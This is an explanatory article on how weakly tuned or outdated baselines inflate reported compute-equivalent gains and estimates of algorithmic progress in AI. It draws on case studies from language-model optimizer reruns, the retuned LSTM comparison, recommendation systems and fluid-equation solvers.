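# How Weak Baselines Affect Estimates of Algorithmic Progress in AI

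## What algorithmic progress is and why baselines matter to it

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a system to a fixed level of performance. If a model that took a month to train in one year takes a week on the same machines two years later, better methods rather than better hardware account for the difference. Forecasters use estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress to judge how soon AI systems will reach new capabilities, and policy researchers use them to judge how far a shortage of computer chips, or a legal limit on their use, would hold developers back.

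Any estimate of algorithmic progress depends on comparing a newer method with an older one, called the baseline. If researchers train the baseline badly, the estimate overstates progress because it includes gains the older method could have achieved with better training.

### Training compute, loss and tuning

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The network contains many adjustable values, called parameters. In pretraining, the first and usually largest phase of training, the developer runs text through the network and adjusts the parameters slightly at each step to improve the predictions. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) used in training, where each FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024)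 uses the standard approximation for training compute, which is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs.

Loss is the error that training reduces. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. A model that typically gives the right token a 1 in 20 chance has a loss of about 3.0, and at 1 in 10 the loss is about 2.3. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss (20 and 10 in these two cases), and lower is better for both measures.

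Loss falls predictably as models grow. Ho and colleagues start from the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. E is the loss that no model can remove, because text is never wholly predictable. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses one published set of constants to calculate that reaching a loss L takes 5.4 × 10¹⁹ / (L − 1.69)^6.5 FLOPs, provided the developer splits the compute well between parameters and training tokens. Because the exponent is so large, cutting the removable part of the loss, L − 1.69, by a tenth takes about twice the compute.

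Researchers must choose some settings before training starts, such as the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, and the strength of dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Tuning means training many copies of a model with different settings and keeping the best. It can use a great deal of compute, which is not included in the figure for the final training run.

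### The compute-equivalent gain

Papers report improvements in units that are hard to compare. For example, Hernandez and Brown (2020) note in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that raising an image classifier's accuracy from 94.99% to 99.99% is far more impressive than raising it from 89% to 94%, although both are gains of five points. Converting improvements into the compute they save puts them on one scale.

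If method A reaches some level of performance with C FLOPs and method B reaches the same level with C/f, the compute-equivalent gain of B over A is f. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) take a model trained the old way with compute C, add the improvement, and estimate the compute C′ that the old way would have needed to perform as well. The gain is C′/C. The two calculations agree as long as the gain is the same at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues drop that assumption and write the gain as a function f(C), so a single number holds only at the amount of compute where it was measured.

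Suppose the old method needs 10²¹ FLOPs to reach a loss of 2.5 and the new one needs 2 × 10²⁰, a compute-equivalent gain of 5. A developer who uses 10²¹ FLOPs with the new method gets a model as good as the old method would have produced with 5 × 10²¹. The developer's effective compute is therefore 5 × 10²¹, which is the compute actually used multiplied by the accumulated compute-equivalent gain. If the developer then quadruples its compute and adopts a second idea with a gain of 2, the accumulated gain is 10 and the effective compute is 4 × 10²², forty times the original 10²¹.

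Hernandez and Brown estimated how much effective compute grew for the largest AI experiments between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied a 300,000-fold growth in compute by a 25-fold gain in efficiency to get a 7.5-million-fold increase, an estimate they describe as more speculative than the rest of their paper. If the efficiency gain is overstated by a factor of 3, the estimated increase is also three times too large.

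### Weak baselines and illusory gains

The procedure of Davidson and colleagues requires the developer to have trained the old method so well that C is the least compute that reaches its performance. Researchers who propose a new method seldom know that minimum. They know how much compute the old method needed with the settings they tried or copied from an earlier paper.

A weak baseline is a comparison method that researchers tuned or trained less than they could have, or chose when a stronger one was available. In the example above, if careful tuning would have cut the old method's compute from 10²¹ FLOPs to 2.5 × 10²⁰, the new method's real gain is 1.25×. The other factor of 4 in the reported 5× gain comes from the old method's poor tuning. The developer's effective compute then drops from 4 × 10²² to 10²². If tuning would have brought the old method down to 2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, the reported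 improvement would be an illusory gain, meaning one that disappears when the baseline gets equal care.

Small lapses are enough to do this. By the formula above, a baseline whose removable loss is about a tenth higher than necessary appears to need twice as much compute. On the flatter curve that Gundlach and colleagues measured with their own small models, the same lapse makes it appear to need about three times as much.

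The long short-term memory network (LSTM), a 1997 design, reads text in order and carries a memory forward. By 2016 researchers had published better scores for two newer designs, the recurrent highway network and a network (labelled NAS) that an automated search had produced. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) ran all three through the same automatic tuner with the same limits on the number of parameters. The tuner adjusted the learning rate, several kinds of dropout and a few other settings, and took thousands of trial runs to settle. The table gives perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a small body of English text that was then a standard test.

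| Design | Best earlier published score | Retuned, 10 million parameters | Retuned, 24 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 (28 million parameters) | 59.6 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 (24 million) | 63.5 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 62.4 (54 million) | 62.7 | 59.7 |

The tuned LSTM with 10 million parameters beat the published scores of both newer designs, one of which had more than five times as many parameters. Tuning improved all three designs, the LSTM by far the most. Melis and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the inventors of the highway network had already tuned it more thoroughly, and they call such tuning nearly unavoidable when developing a model. The papers that used the LSTM for comparison had not given it the same attention.

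Retraining with different random starting values moved scores by about 0.4, and Melis and colleagues treat a gap of 1.0 as reliable. The LSTM's lead of 3.9 over the highway network is well above that threshold, but its lead of 1.4 over NAS at the larger size is only slightly above it. The LSTM also came first on a second collection, Wikitext-2. On a third, which tests character-by-character prediction, the LSTM and the highway network nearly tied, with NAS behind. The best scores there fell slightly short of the published record, probably because the runs were about a tenth as long. Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their set-up favoured LSTMs, and they concluded that the designs were closely matched. The evidence therefore supports calling the newer designs' claimed lead illusory, but gives much weaker support for ranking the LSTM above them. It also doesn't yield a compute-equivalent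 gain, because the comparison held the number of parameters fixed and did not count FLOPs.

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, cite the case as an example of a wider habit of crediting a new architecture with gains that came from tuning. They suspect that peer reviewers encourage this habit by favoring technical novelty.

The field had still advanced. The score of an LSTM with 10 million parameters improved from 82.7 in a 2014 paper to 59.6 in 2017, and Gundlach and colleagues count both better training recipes and new architectures as algorithmic progress. The earlier papers were wrong about the source of the improvement. A weak baseline can therefore distort an estimate of what one idea contributed without changing the estimate of the field's total progress.

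Whether a baseline is weak is a matter of degree, because nobody can prove that its settings are the best possible. Gundlach and colleagues modelled their LSTM baseline on the work of Melis and colleagues, but they still warn that a full search for better settings at every scale might narrow the gap they measured between LSTMs and transformers, the design behind current language models.

### One idea, the whole field, and catching up

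Three different numbers go by the name of algorithmic progress, and confusing them produces errors as large as any weak baseline.

The gain from one idea is a ratio that doesn't involve time. In 2022 researchers found that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Ho and colleagues calculate that correcting this cuts the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 2 to 4 at the scale of the largest models of the time.

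The field's yearly rate of algorithmic progress measures how fast the compute needed for a fixed performance falls, whatever the cause. Ho and colleagues estimate that this compute halves about every eight months. Calculating the rate from the gains of single ideas also requires knowing how many ideas arrive in a year, how many developers adopt them, and how much the ideas overlap. If most of the gains came from weak baselines, researchers could report a dozen twofold gains in a year while the field advanced by much less than a factor of two.

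The rate also depends on the reference algorithm, the fixed older method against which progress is measured. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that activate only part of the network for each token. The series improves by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. Its advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of 2, so the yearly rate against that baseline is zero.

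Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that an earlier model already reached. The distinction between catch-up and frontier progress is central to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI. Catch-up progress can be measured fairly directly from release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. Measuring frontier progress requires guessing what an old method would have achieved with far more compute than anyone gave it. Catching up may also be easier, because later developers know the capability is reachable and can train a small model on text written by a larger one, a technique called distillation. The baseline in catch-up figures is the first model to reach the capability, and its developer may have had little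 reason to save compute.

Many published rates also include the effect of better training data. A contributor to Gradient Updates, a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, argues that data may account for most of the measured improvement and therefore prefers to call the combined figure "software progress". Posts in the newsletter do not necessarily reflect Epoch AI's views.

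### Why the rate matters

Forecasters often assume that capability depends on effective compute, then estimate when effective compute will reach some target. Suppose the target is a thousandfold increase and the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, close to the recent trend. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the target is about 2.8 years away. If they actually improve 1.5-fold a year, it is about 3.9 years away. If compute stayed constant, the same two rates would give 6.3 and 17 years. The same error in the rate therefore shifts the forecast by about a year when compute grows fourfold a year, and by more than a decade when compute is constant.

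Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, an older forecasting tool, includes an estimate of algorithmic progress in its forecasts. The default is 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or about 2.5-fold, with an 80% interval from roughly 1.8-fold to 6-fold. This estimate comes from a study of image recognition, and a separate multiplier adjusts for the difference between that field and the far more capable systems the tool is meant to predict.

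For limits on compute, the catch-up rate matters most. Each year, a rule that applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs covers fewer of the models that reach a given capability. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOPs today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in two years, well below the threshold. Improvements made after pretraining widen the gap further. Davidson and colleagues found that these typically use less than 1% of the original training compute, so many more actors can make them. They suggest that developers apply protective measures at capability levels below those known to be dangerous.

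Researchers disagree about whether scarce compute would also slow the discovery of better methods. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that hardware constraints would cease to matter if AI systems could improve AI software in a self-reinforcing loop. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a team at the University of Chicago's XLab found that the largest past advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate, which would make such a loop harder to start. Gundlach and colleagues also argue that a cap on compute would slow algorithmic progress if most of the measured gains appear only at large scale. However, their experiments were small, and the conclusion depends on extrapolating across several orders of magnitude.

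## How a weak baseline inflates a published gain

Researchers who report a compute-equivalent gain choose the settings for both the baseline and the new method, and they decide how many times to try each. To see how those choices affect the result, write the reported gain G as a product:

G = g × s × l

The real gain, g, is the baseline's compute divided by the new method's compute when researchers tune both with equal care and report a typical run of each. The shortfall, s, is the compute the baseline used in the published comparison divided by the compute it needs after careful tuning. The luck of the selected run, l, is the compute the new method typically needs divided by the compute it needed in the reported run. The product of the three is the published gain, because everything cancels except the two published compute figures.

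In the earlier example of a reported 5× gain, s is 4 and the real gain is 1.25. Suppose also that the new method's figure of 2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs came from its best run and that a typical run needs 2.2 × 10²⁰. Then l is 1.1 and g is only 1.14.

Either error can also make the gain look too small, as when researchers tune the new method badly or the baseline has a lucky run. But the bias is usually upward, because the people doing the tuning have a new method to promote.

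In *AutoTuneBench* (2026), a study of AI agents that speed up the software for running language models, the best version of one small graphics-chip routine ran 10.6 times as fast as the naive file the agent started from, but only 2.03 times as fast as a competent baseline. Using the naive file as the baseline would therefore have inflated the gain by a factor of about 5.2. The researchers report the 2.03 figure and automatically set aside any ratio above 10 as suspect.

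### Unequal tuning

The Well is a 15-terabyte collection of physics simulations for testing neural networks that predict how a physical system evolves. Its creators trained four networks with little or no tuning and a limit of 12 hours per run, then published their error figures. They described the figures as examples, but other researchers later used them as benchmarks to beat.

Pincha, Dimnaku and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset*, retuned one of the four designs. They tried tens of settings per task, kept the 12-hour limit for each run, and gave their models one past state of the simulation instead of up to four. Their models had lower error than the published versions of that design and a close relative on 15 of 17 tasks. The published error for the same design ranged from 0.9 to more than 75 times the retuned error, with a median of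 4.6 times. On a typical task, a new method that cut the published error fourfold would have done no better than the old design after a short search over its settings.

These are ratios of error, not compute. Pincha and colleagues ran each selected setting only once, so some of the small differences may be noise. The 12-hour limit covers a single run, and a comparison of final runs leaves out the search, which used far more machine time.

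Even researchers who try to equalize budgets can fail. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) compares three programs that choose and tune models automatically, all given the same nominal time budget. The budget was a hard limit for two of them, but the researchers' own system used it only as a check inside its search loop. The researchers recommend reporting the time each system actually took. In *REFORMS*, a checklist for scientists who use machine learning, Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023) ask researchers to explain how they trained and optimized their baselines, because a baseline can be weak if it was selected by a different procedure from the new model.

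### Outdated baseline scores

Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019), in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, examined five years of papers on predicting film ratings. The papers tested methods on a standard set of ten million ratings and scored them by the typical size of their prediction error, so lower is better. They reported a score of 0.8197 for an older method, Bayesian matrix factorization. Rendle and colleagues set up the same method carefully and got 0.7633, while the best score from any of the newer methods was 0.7634. Adding techniques that had been known for almost a decade lowered the old method's score to 0.7485.

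Statistical tests did not reveal the problem. One paper reported a standard deviation of 0.0004 for the old method's score, while the error from poor set-up was 0.0564, about 140 times as large. The standard deviation measures how much results vary within one set-up, so it can be tiny even when the set-up is bad. Searching over settings doesn't fully solve the problem either. Rendle and colleagues suspect that researchers who are new to a method search too narrow a range and miss steps an expert would take for granted, such as shuffling the data.

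*Revisiting the Performance of iALS on Item Recommendation Benchmarks* (2021) retested iALS, a recommendation method more than a decade old, on four benchmarks where others had reported poor results for it. When the researchers tuned it by hand instead of with off-the-shelf automated search, iALS beat the published scores of every other algorithm on at least half of the measures.

### Leaving out a simple method

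A comparison can also have a shortfall when researchers run every baseline well but leave out the strongest existing method. The shortfall is then the chosen baseline's compute divided by the strongest method's compute.

*Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects several cases in which complex models failed to beat simple ones. In one test of predicting how cells respond when scientists alter their genes, none of seven deep learning models beat simple baselines. In long-term forecasting, single-layer linear models beat the transformers tested on nine datasets. Comparisons in language-model research are more likely to omit a recent training recipe than a simple model. A researcher who compares a new idea with a plain transformer from several years ago may credit the idea with efficiency gains that other developers already had.

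### Picking the best of several runs

Suppose researchers train the new method ten times from different random starting values and report the best run, but train the baseline only once. If the results follow a normal distribution, the best of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations better than the mean. If one standard deviation is 1% of the removable loss, that is a 1.5% reduction, which is equivalent to about 10% more compute under the formula given earlier for language models. A change that does nothing would therefore appear to be a 1.1× gain. Reporting the best of ten baseline runs as well would roughly cancel the error.

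Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares corrections for it by whether the reported gap between a tuned system and its default version has the right sign.

Choosing settings by their score on the test data produces the same kind of error. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) measures the inflation from one search over 30 random settings. According to the paper, its experiments do not capture the inflation that can build up across a field when many groups reuse a test set and publish mainly their successes.

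Selective reporting is easier to see in research on fluid equations, where neural networks compete with conventional numerical solvers. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, compared two groups of papers. Of the 76 papers in which researchers claimed that their network beat a conventional solver, 61 (80%) gave the comparison in the abstract. Of the 60 papers that used a type of network known to be slower than conventional solvers on such problems, only 5 (8%) gave the comparison there. McGreivy and Hakim call this evidence of reporting bias rather than proof.

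### Multiplying gains from successive papers

A chained estimate multiplies the gains that successive papers report. Suppose ten papers each report a gain of 1.3× over the one before, of which 1.05× is real. The chain gives 1.3¹⁰, or 13.8×, while the true total is 1.05¹⁰, or 1.63×. If the papers span five years, the chain implies progress of 1.69× a year when the real rate is 1.10×. Even 1.63× is too high if the improvements overlap, because their gains then don't multiply in full.

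When each team reruns its predecessor's method badly, every new paper adds another shortfall to the total error. As a result, a field that publishes more papers appears to advance faster.

In information retrieval, the study of search engines, *Improvements that don't add up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) analyzed results on shared test collections published at two leading conferences. Most researchers reported only their own experiments, so a lack of overall improvement could go unnoticed. A related paper of theirs, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, found that many papers from 1998 to 2008 claimed significant improvements, yet absolute effectiveness on one widely used group of collections had not improved overall. Armstrong and colleagues attributed this to the "selection of weak baselines that can create an illusion of incremental improvement" (quoted in Lin, 2018).

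Chaining the gains does not compound the error if each team compares its method with the best result its predecessor achieved. Let A₀ be the compute the original method used to reach the target performance, A₁ the compute the first team used, and so on up to A₁₀. The reported gains are A₀/A₁, A₁/A₂ and so on, and their product is A₀/A₁₀ because the intermediate terms cancel. If every run, including the original, used 1.24 times the compute its method needed, the chain still gives 1.63×. If only the original run did, the chain gives 2.02×, which is too high but far below 13.8×.

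The error from a weak starting point never cancels, however. Inventors of new film-rating methods reported scores that improved from 0.7815 in 2013 to 0.7634 in 2017. These were real results on the same test, so the comparisons in the middle of the chain were sound. The field had made large gains over the old method's published score of 0.8197, but none over the 0.7633 that the same method scored in a careful rerun. The endpoint is also uncertain because, as Rendle and colleagues point out, the newer methods might have improved with more tuning.

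The same reasoning applies to a yearly rate measured between the best results of two different years. Suppose the compute a well-tuned model needs falls threefold a year for four years, a total of 81×. If the best published models use twice the necessary compute at both dates, the measured fall is still 81× and the rate is correct. If they use twice the necessary compute at the start but only the necessary amount at the end, the measured fall is 162×, or 3.6× a year. In the reverse case, the measured rate is 2.5× a year. Measuring over a longer period reduces the error. If the excess compute in the first case disappeared over eight years instead of four, the measured rate would be 3.3× a year.

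A shrinking shortfall may partly reflect algorithmic progress, which includes better training recipes. That progress does not include gains that come only from searching more extensively for settings that earlier developers could have found with the tools they had.

### How common weak baselines are

In *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, Ritzert (2026) used a language model to extract 27,723 results on 111 datasets from 885 peer-reviewed papers about models that learn from networks, such as molecules or citation links. For each result, he checked whether another paper had already reported a significantly better score for the same method on the same dataset.

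In 67.1% of the papers he analyzed, at least one result was out of date in this way, but only 16.8% of individual results were. The second figure is the better guide to how often a single comparison is off, because a paper with six comparable results would have about a two in three chance of containing an outdated one even if such results were scattered at random. The errors were often large, and in 38.5% of cases the better score closed at least half the gap between the method's score in the paper and the best known result on the dataset.

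Some of Ritzert's choices push these figures up. He treated any difference as significant when neither paper gave a standard deviation, and some results may come from incompatible tests. Missing results can push the figures down by hiding better scores. In a check on ten papers, his system found only 64% of the results, though almost all of those it found were correct. An outdated baseline doesn't prove that the new method would lose to a good one. The rates were lower on a group of datasets with a maintained public leaderboard, where researchers can easily look up the best score.

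Ellington and colleagues tested whether a strong baseline was missing from papers that presented deep learning methods. They took 36 prediction tasks from such papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, attempted each task five times, writing one script per attempt. The scripts ran for at most 30 minutes on ordinary processors and could not use pretrained models. The researchers then calculated how much of the gap between a trivial guess and the published model each script closed.

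The median task score was 95.5% and the mean was 85.7%, but six of the 36 tasks scored below 50%. In 12 tasks, the median attempt matched or beat the published model.

Of the 157 scripts that produced a score, 47 used a neural-network library, so the baselines were not always simple. For most tasks the agent could read the score it had to match, and the model may have seen the papers in training. The tasks came only from studies that had released their data. Closing 95.5% of a gap in score can leave a large gap in compute, because the last few percent of improvement in a language model's loss take the most compute.

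McGreivy and Hakim found the highest rate of weak baselines and came closest to measuring the shortfall in compute. They searched for papers available by April 2023 that compared the speed of a neural network and a conventional solver on fluid equations. Of the 76 that claimed the network was better, they judged that 60 (79%) used a weak baseline, 14 used a strong one, and 2 were doubtful. They required a paper to compare the two methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, and to use an efficient solver. Many papers broke the accuracy rule by timing a highly accurate solver against a less accurate network, even though the solver could also have run faster at lower accuracy.

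They also reran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. In nine, the stronger baseline was at least 100 times as fast as the original, and in seven it beat the network. The last column of the table shows the shortfall implied by four of these cases.

| Problem | Published result for the network | Result against a stronger baseline | Implied shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompressible flow, two dimensions | 1,000× faster | 7× faster | about 140 |
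| Advection (a substance carried by a flow), one dimension | 24× faster | 10× slower | 240 |
| Burgers' equation (a simplified flow model), one dimension | 1,000× faster | 10× slower | 10,000 |
| Poisson's equation (used to find pressure in a flow), two dimensions | 12× faster | 35 to 500× slower | 420 to 6,000 |

The ten papers were mostly highly cited ones on simple problems, not a random sample. McGreivy and Hakim also judged the baselines themselves, though they counted a paper as meeting a rule when they were unsure. Papers with strong baselines tended to report smaller gains.

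### What these studies imply for language models

These studies found weak baselines in leading conferences and journals, and in fields with very different methods, which makes it hard to assume that peer review removes them. None of the studies sampled research on language-model pretraining, but the retuned LSTM shows that language modeling has had the same problem.

The size of the shortfall is much less likely to carry over to language models. Researchers who train networks on fluid equations were competing with solvers from another discipline, which few of them knew well. Language-model researchers compare new ideas with recipes they use every day, so shortfalls in the hundreds are implausible for them. The rule about equal accuracy still applies directly. By the earlier formula, a new model whose removable loss is 3% higher than the baseline's should need about 18% less compute even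 without a better algorithm, so a researcher who treats the two models as equally good counts that saving as progress.

The yearly rate of progress depends on the methods developers adopt, and developers about to pay for a large training run have good reason to test an idea against their own baselines first. Ideas with illusory gains should often fail that test, so a forecaster also can't discount the yearly rate by the share of papers with weak baselines. That share matters much more for estimates that multiply together or average the gains claimed in papers.

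Large models add a difficulty that the three studies mostly avoided. Researchers can rerun a film-rating model or a small graph network dozens of times, but few teams have the resources to do that with a large language model. Instead, they tune small versions and assume that the settings will suit a big one. Rendle and colleagues say that uncertainty about whether this works is one reason baselines are hard to run properly. A small-scale rerun can therefore show that a baseline was weak at that scale without establishing how much the new method saves at full size.

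## Claimed training speedups when others rerun them

Researchers who rerun someone else's method have less reason to favor it than its inventors do, and they can tune the baseline themselves. Their reruns are therefore the best available evidence of how much of a claimed training speedup is real.

The surviving share is the logarithm of the gain found in the rerun divided by the logarithm of the claimed gain. If the inventors claimed 1.5× and a rerun found 1.1×, the share is 0.095 / 0.405, or about 0.24. A share of 1 means that the rerun found the full claimed gain, 0 means that it found no gain, and a negative share means that the method made training slower.

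The definition uses logarithms because gains multiply. If ten claims multiply to 100× and each has a surviving share of 0.24, the real total is 100^0.24, or about 3×. But the share is unreliable for small claims. If a claimed speedup of 1.1× is real, a rerun with an error of 0.05 either way could give a share anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5.

### Reruns from 2020 to 2023

An optimizer is the rule for changing a model's parameters at each step of training. Most developers of language models use AdamW, which scales the step separately for each parameter. In *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2020), Schmidt and colleagues retested the optimizers of the time. According to *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025), the retest showed that the best optimizer depended on the problem and that unequal tuning could account for most of the claimed speedups.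 The retest did not include language-model pretraining.

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang and colleagues trained more than 40 published transformer modifications in one codebase with one recipe, on a model of about 220 million parameters. Zhao, Lu and colleagues, in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026), count only about five of these as meaningful improvements. A shared recipe may not suit every design, so Narang and colleagues also tuned one of them, the Universal Transformer, separately, but it still underperformed in 23 of 25 tuning sweeps. They compared models by performance after equal training, so their results don't give a compute-equivalent gain or a surviving share.

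Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, retested six methods for cheaper training:

- Layer stacking trains a shallow network, then copies its layers to make a deeper one.
- Layer dropping skips randomly chosen layers during training.
- Selective backprop and RHO loss pick out the most useful training examples and skip the rest.
- Lion and Sophia are optimizers meant to replace AdamW.

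*No Train No Gain* tested six methods for speeding up training, using versions of BERT and T5, two older language models. It tuned each method by its pretraining loss and gave it 6, 12 or 24 hours on a single GPU. Layer stacking helped when time was short. After six hours of pretraining, a T5 model trained with it scored 38.9 on an instruction-following test, against 34.2 for the baseline. After 24 hours it still scored 38.9, but the baseline had reached 39.5. With the 24-hour budget, none of the six methods clearly improved performance on tasks after pretraining.

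Sophia's inventors claimed a twofold speedup over AdamW. Kaddour and colleagues found no speedup on BERT, even without counting the time Sophia spends on extra calculations. On T5, Sophia and Lion both finished more than five points behind AdamW after 24 hours.

Kaddour and colleagues attribute many of the original claims to the learning-rate schedule. Developers usually start with a high learning rate and lower it towards zero, and a model reaches its best performance only at the end of that decline. Suppose the baseline and a new method both train for 100,000 steps, and the new method finishes in 20 hours while the baseline needs 24. At 20 hours the new method looks much better, because the baseline's learning rate is still too high. If the researchers had set the baseline's schedule to end at 20 hours, the two might have tied. Kaddour and colleagues saw this problem in the original papers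 for four of the six methods, including Sophia.

Wen and colleagues explain Sophia's case differently. They think its inventors tuned AdamW's learning rate properly, but with a data loader that did not fully shuffle the training text. AdamW's best learning rate was much lower with that loader than with fully shuffled text. They too found no significant speedup from Sophia on models below 500 million parameters, so two separate reruns have found almost none of the claimed speedup.

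### The AlgoPerf competition

A working group at MLCommons, an engineering consortium, argued in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) that work on training algorithms had stalled because researchers lacked a convincing way to compare them. The group created AlgoPerf, an open competition that measures how quickly an algorithm trains several networks to a fixed level of performance on identical machines. The tasks include image recognition, speech recognition and translation.

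The rules limit tuning. In one division, entrants submit one range of settings for all tasks. The organizers try five combinations from that range and keep the fastest run, then repeat this five times and use the median. In the other division, entrants either fix every setting in advance or spend their own training time on tuning.

*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first competition, which drew 18 submissions from 10 teams. Distributed Shampoo won the external-tuning division. Averaged over eight tasks, it took about 28% less time than the organizers' baseline (a 1.39× speedup). The baseline was NAdamW, a version of AdamW that estimates the direction of each step more accurately. In the self-tuning division, only the winner beat the division's baseline, taking about 8% less time (a 1.09× speedup).

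Distributed Shampoo's advantage varied widely by task. By the organizers' measured times, it needed less than half the baseline's time on an image task and a molecular-graph task. It saved only 5% on one of the speech tasks and 7% on translation, where another entry finished in less than half Shampoo's time. No task involved training a model to predict the next token, and the organizers suggest adding one.

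AlgoPerf doesn't show how much of a claimed speedup survives a rerun, because the organizers did not compare the results with earlier claims. People often complain that reruns fail because a skeptical outsider tuned the method badly. That complaint doesn't apply here, because each team chose the settings for its own algorithm.

### Optimizers for language-model pretraining

Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They trained each model on 20 to 160 tokens per parameter; a 2022 study found that a ratio of roughly 20 was most efficient. For models of up to about 500 million parameters, they tuned one setting at a time for each optimizer, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change did. For the largest models, they predicted good settings from the smaller ones. When they ran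 a full search for AdamW at that size, the loss was at most 0.003 lower than with the predicted settings.

To measure a speedup, they fitted a curve of AdamW's loss against the number of training tokens. If a new optimizer reached some loss with 10 billion tokens and AdamW would need 13 billion according to the curve, they recorded a gain of 1.3×. The table combines their results with the claims they list from earlier papers, and the shares are calculated from the two.

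| Optimizer | Claimed gain | Rerun gain, up to about 500 million parameters | Surviving share | Rerun gain, 1.2 billion parameters | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2× | about 1.3× | 0.38 | about 1.1× | 0.14 |
| SOAP | 1.4× | about 1.3× | 0.78 | about 1.1× | 0.28 |
| MARS | 2× | under 1.2× on average | under 0.26 | not tested | |
| Cautious AdamW | 2× | under 1.2× on average | under 0.26 | not tested | |
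| Sophia | 2× | no significant gain | about 0 | not tested | |

The rerun gains are rounded. The largest gain Wen and colleagues measured for any optimizer was about 1.4×. SOAP has by far the highest share in the table, and its inventors were among the few who tuned the baseline separately.

Much of the gain that disappeared in reruns came from AdamW's settings. Many papers, including those on MARS and Cautious AdamW, copied the recipe for GPT-3, a 2020 language model from OpenAI. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model of 100 million parameters, so the baseline's shortfall was as large as the whole claimed gain. They also object that, in one paper behind the 2× claim for Muon, the researchers fixed the same learning rate and weight decay for both optimizers and compared unfinished runs. Weight decay pulls every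 parameter slightly towards zero at each step, and its best strength varies from one optimizer to another.

A baseline with reasonable settings can still improve with further tuning. For one small model, Wen and colleagues started with AdamW settings close to those in the original paper. Doubling the warm-up, the early phase in which the learning rate rises, and halving the number of text sequences per step lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.263. If the formula given earlier for language models applies here, that improvement is equivalent to about 15% more compute, which is more than Muon's gain over AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters.

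At that size, a better baseline removes most of the remaining speedup. Muon and SOAP were no longer significantly faster than NAdamW, which adds a technique from 2016 to AdamW. On ten tests of knowledge and reasoning, the largest Muon model averaged 66.98% and the AdamW model 67.15%. The speedups are also measured in tokens, which leaves out the extra computation that Muon and SOAP do at each step. Wen and colleagues cite evidence that efficient code keeps this overhead below 10%, but an overhead close to 10% would nearly cancel a 1.1× gain in tokens.

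The gain from the best optimizers therefore depended on scale, falling as models grew and rising as each model received more data. By contrast, Gundlach and colleagues found that Adam's advantage over plain gradient descent changed little as compute increased, though they used much smaller models. Wen and colleagues also fitted curves to 16 runs with AdamW and Muon. The curves predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with about 20 tokens per parameter. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest model in those runs was about a sixth of that size.

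### Two careful reruns that disagree

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) ran a similar comparison at about the same time in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, training 2,900 models of up to 720 million parameters over roughly 30,000 GPU hours. They agree with Wen and colleagues that copied settings distort comparisons. For example, popular code lowers the learning rate only to a tenth of its peak, but lowering it to a hundredth gave much better results. After they replaced several such defaults, AdamW beat SOAP on a model of 583 million parameters.

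The two teams rank the optimizers differently, however. At 720 million parameters, Semenov and colleagues got the best results from MARS and AdEMAMix, a variant of AdamW with an additional, slower average of past updates. Wen and colleagues found Muon well ahead of MARS. With longer training on more data, SOAP's advantage over AdamW grew in Wen and colleagues' tests, but in Semenov and colleagues' tests AdamW caught up with SOAP and then passed it.

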